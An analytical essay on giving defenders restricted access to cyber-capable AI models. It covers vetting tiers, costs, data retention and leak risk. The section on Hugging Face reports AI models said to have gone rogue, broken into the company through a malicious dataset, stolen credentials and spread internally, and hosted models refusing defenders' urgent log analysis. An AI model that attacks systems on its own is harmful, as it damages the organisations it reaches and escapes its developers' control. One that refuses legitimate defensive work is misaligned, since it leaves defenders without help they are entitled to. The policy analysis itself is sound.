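Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped develop the idea of differential access, argue in *Beyond Glasswing* (Lawfare, 2026) that defenders will waste a head start unless somebody helps them use it. They compare restricting a model to a pandemic lockdown, which doesn't cure anyone but gives people time to make and distribute a vaccine.

A hospital, for example, needs people who can supervise an AI tool and connect it to old equipment without disrupting patients' care, but it competes for them with banks that pay more. It may also be unable to install a patch because the affected machine has to keep running. Finding more flaws can then leave the hospital worse off, because attackers learn about flaws it can't fix.

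Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which services need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to set the tools up. They doubt that companies will do this on their own, because hospitals, ports and utilities are a small and fragmented market. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on finding and fixing flaws in hospital systems, and uses digital copies of hospitals for testing.

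Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that price can also be an obstacle for defenders. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a utility could qualify for access and still be unable to afford routine scans. They recommend also giving defenders cheaper models and helping them decide which flaws matter and what to do when patching is impossible.

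Giving large companies access first still helps a hospital with no security staff. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the hospital benefits if it installs the update. But Microsoft can't fix a specialised medical device made by another company, or remove an old password that still opens the hospital's network.

Anthropic has answered some of these criticisms. It announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that security firms would build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals and utilities already use. It also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, following $4 million in direct donations. In October it promised to send engineers to operators of critical infrastructure.

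Building the model into existing products should help organisations that have a security supplier but no AI specialists. The credits are less suited to the main problem, because they pay for running Claude and the scarcest resource has been people to check reports and write fixes. Grants can fund patching as well as scanning, and an AI model can draft a patch, but somebody still has to check that the patch doesn't break anything.

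OSS Scanner has a similar limitation. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Well-run projects can get reports without waiting for human review, but an overwhelmed volunteer would only receive more unverified reports.

### What the controls cost defenders

Defenders who apply for access have to identify themselves and wait. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access, its broadest tier, within a few days, but reviews for Red Team Access take a few weeks. Anthropic says individual researchers can't apply for Red Team Access, however good their record is.

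Approval doesn't end refusals either. Todd reports that Anthropic tested its models by asking them to carry out multi-stage attacks. The safeguards for Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same success rate as with no safeguards. Anthropic presents this as proof that its tiers work, since Defense Access isn't meant for simulated attacks. But an independent tester who simulates attacks for small clients can get only Defense Access, which blocks most of that work.

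Vetted users also give up some privacy. Anthropic has required them to let it keep their data to check for misuse. For a security firm, that data may include clients' code and descriptions of unfixed flaws. Some contracts forbid sharing such material with another company, and it would be very useful to a thief who broke into the provider's records. In October, Anthropic expected to offer an option without data retention later that autumn.

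These drawbacks are easy to overlook because they don't appear in any count of attacks. For example, a researcher who gives up after three refusals may leave a flaw unreported.

### How Hugging Face defended itself

In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. It got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

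The company then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff first sent the log to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own servers. It helped them rebuild the sequence of events in hours instead of the usual days.

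Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 mainly because it would do the work. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. GLM-5.2 lagged behind the best closed models, but that mattered little for reading a log.

*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model had gone rogue and carried out the attack. The case is good evidence that safeguards can stop a defender when the need is urgent. Because the attackers were OpenAI's own models, the case is not evidence about what criminals can do, and vetting customers wouldn't have prevented it.

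People drew different conclusions from it. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, argued that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that it is dangerous to rely on leading American companies' closed models during an attack. His business depends on open models, which gives him a reason to say so. Hugging Face was more restrained in its account. The company asked defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an incident, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

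Vetted access might have avoided the refusals if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. Hugging Face doesn't mention in its account whether it had. Applying after the break-in would have been too slow, since even approval within a few days would have come after the weekend when the intruder was active. Vetting also wouldn't have kept the credentials inside the company. But a small hospital can't easily copy Hugging Face's solution of running GLM-5.2 itself, because it lacks the hardware and the staff.

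### A few defenders or many?

Admitting more defenders means more repairs, but also more people who might leak the model. The chance of at least one leak in the 143 days before GLM-5.3's publication is about 62%, by the earlier rough calculation for 50 organisations. With 200 organisations, roughly Glasswing's size after June, it rises to about 98%.

By that measure, even a small programme will probably leak, but most leaks may be as harmless as the one to the Discord group seems to have been. If only one leak in twenty gives a criminal usable access, the chance of a criminal getting such access is about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200. The broader programme would have four times as many defenders, and the risk would be 13 percentage points higher. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why the kind of leak matters more than the number of leaks.

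The benefit of a larger group depends on whether its members can repair the flaws they find. Another hundred companies searching the same open-source programs would mostly add to the backlog of the volunteers who maintain them, whereas companies searching their own code would have their own programmers to fix it. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its tool for scanning code, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributed this speed largely to the fact that companies were fixing their own software. They were using Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, so they didn't need a restricted model for those repairs.

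Since August, Claude Security has also given customers a restricted model's results without giving them access to the model. Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches, but the customer can't ask it for an exploit. Stealing such an account would get a thief much less than stealing a Glasswing member's log-in. The remaining danger is that someone will scan code that isn't theirs. Anyone can copy an open-source program, and a list of its unfixed flaws would be valuable to a criminal who could use GLM-5.3 to write the exploits. Anthropic therefore has to check whose code it is scanning as well as who the customer is.
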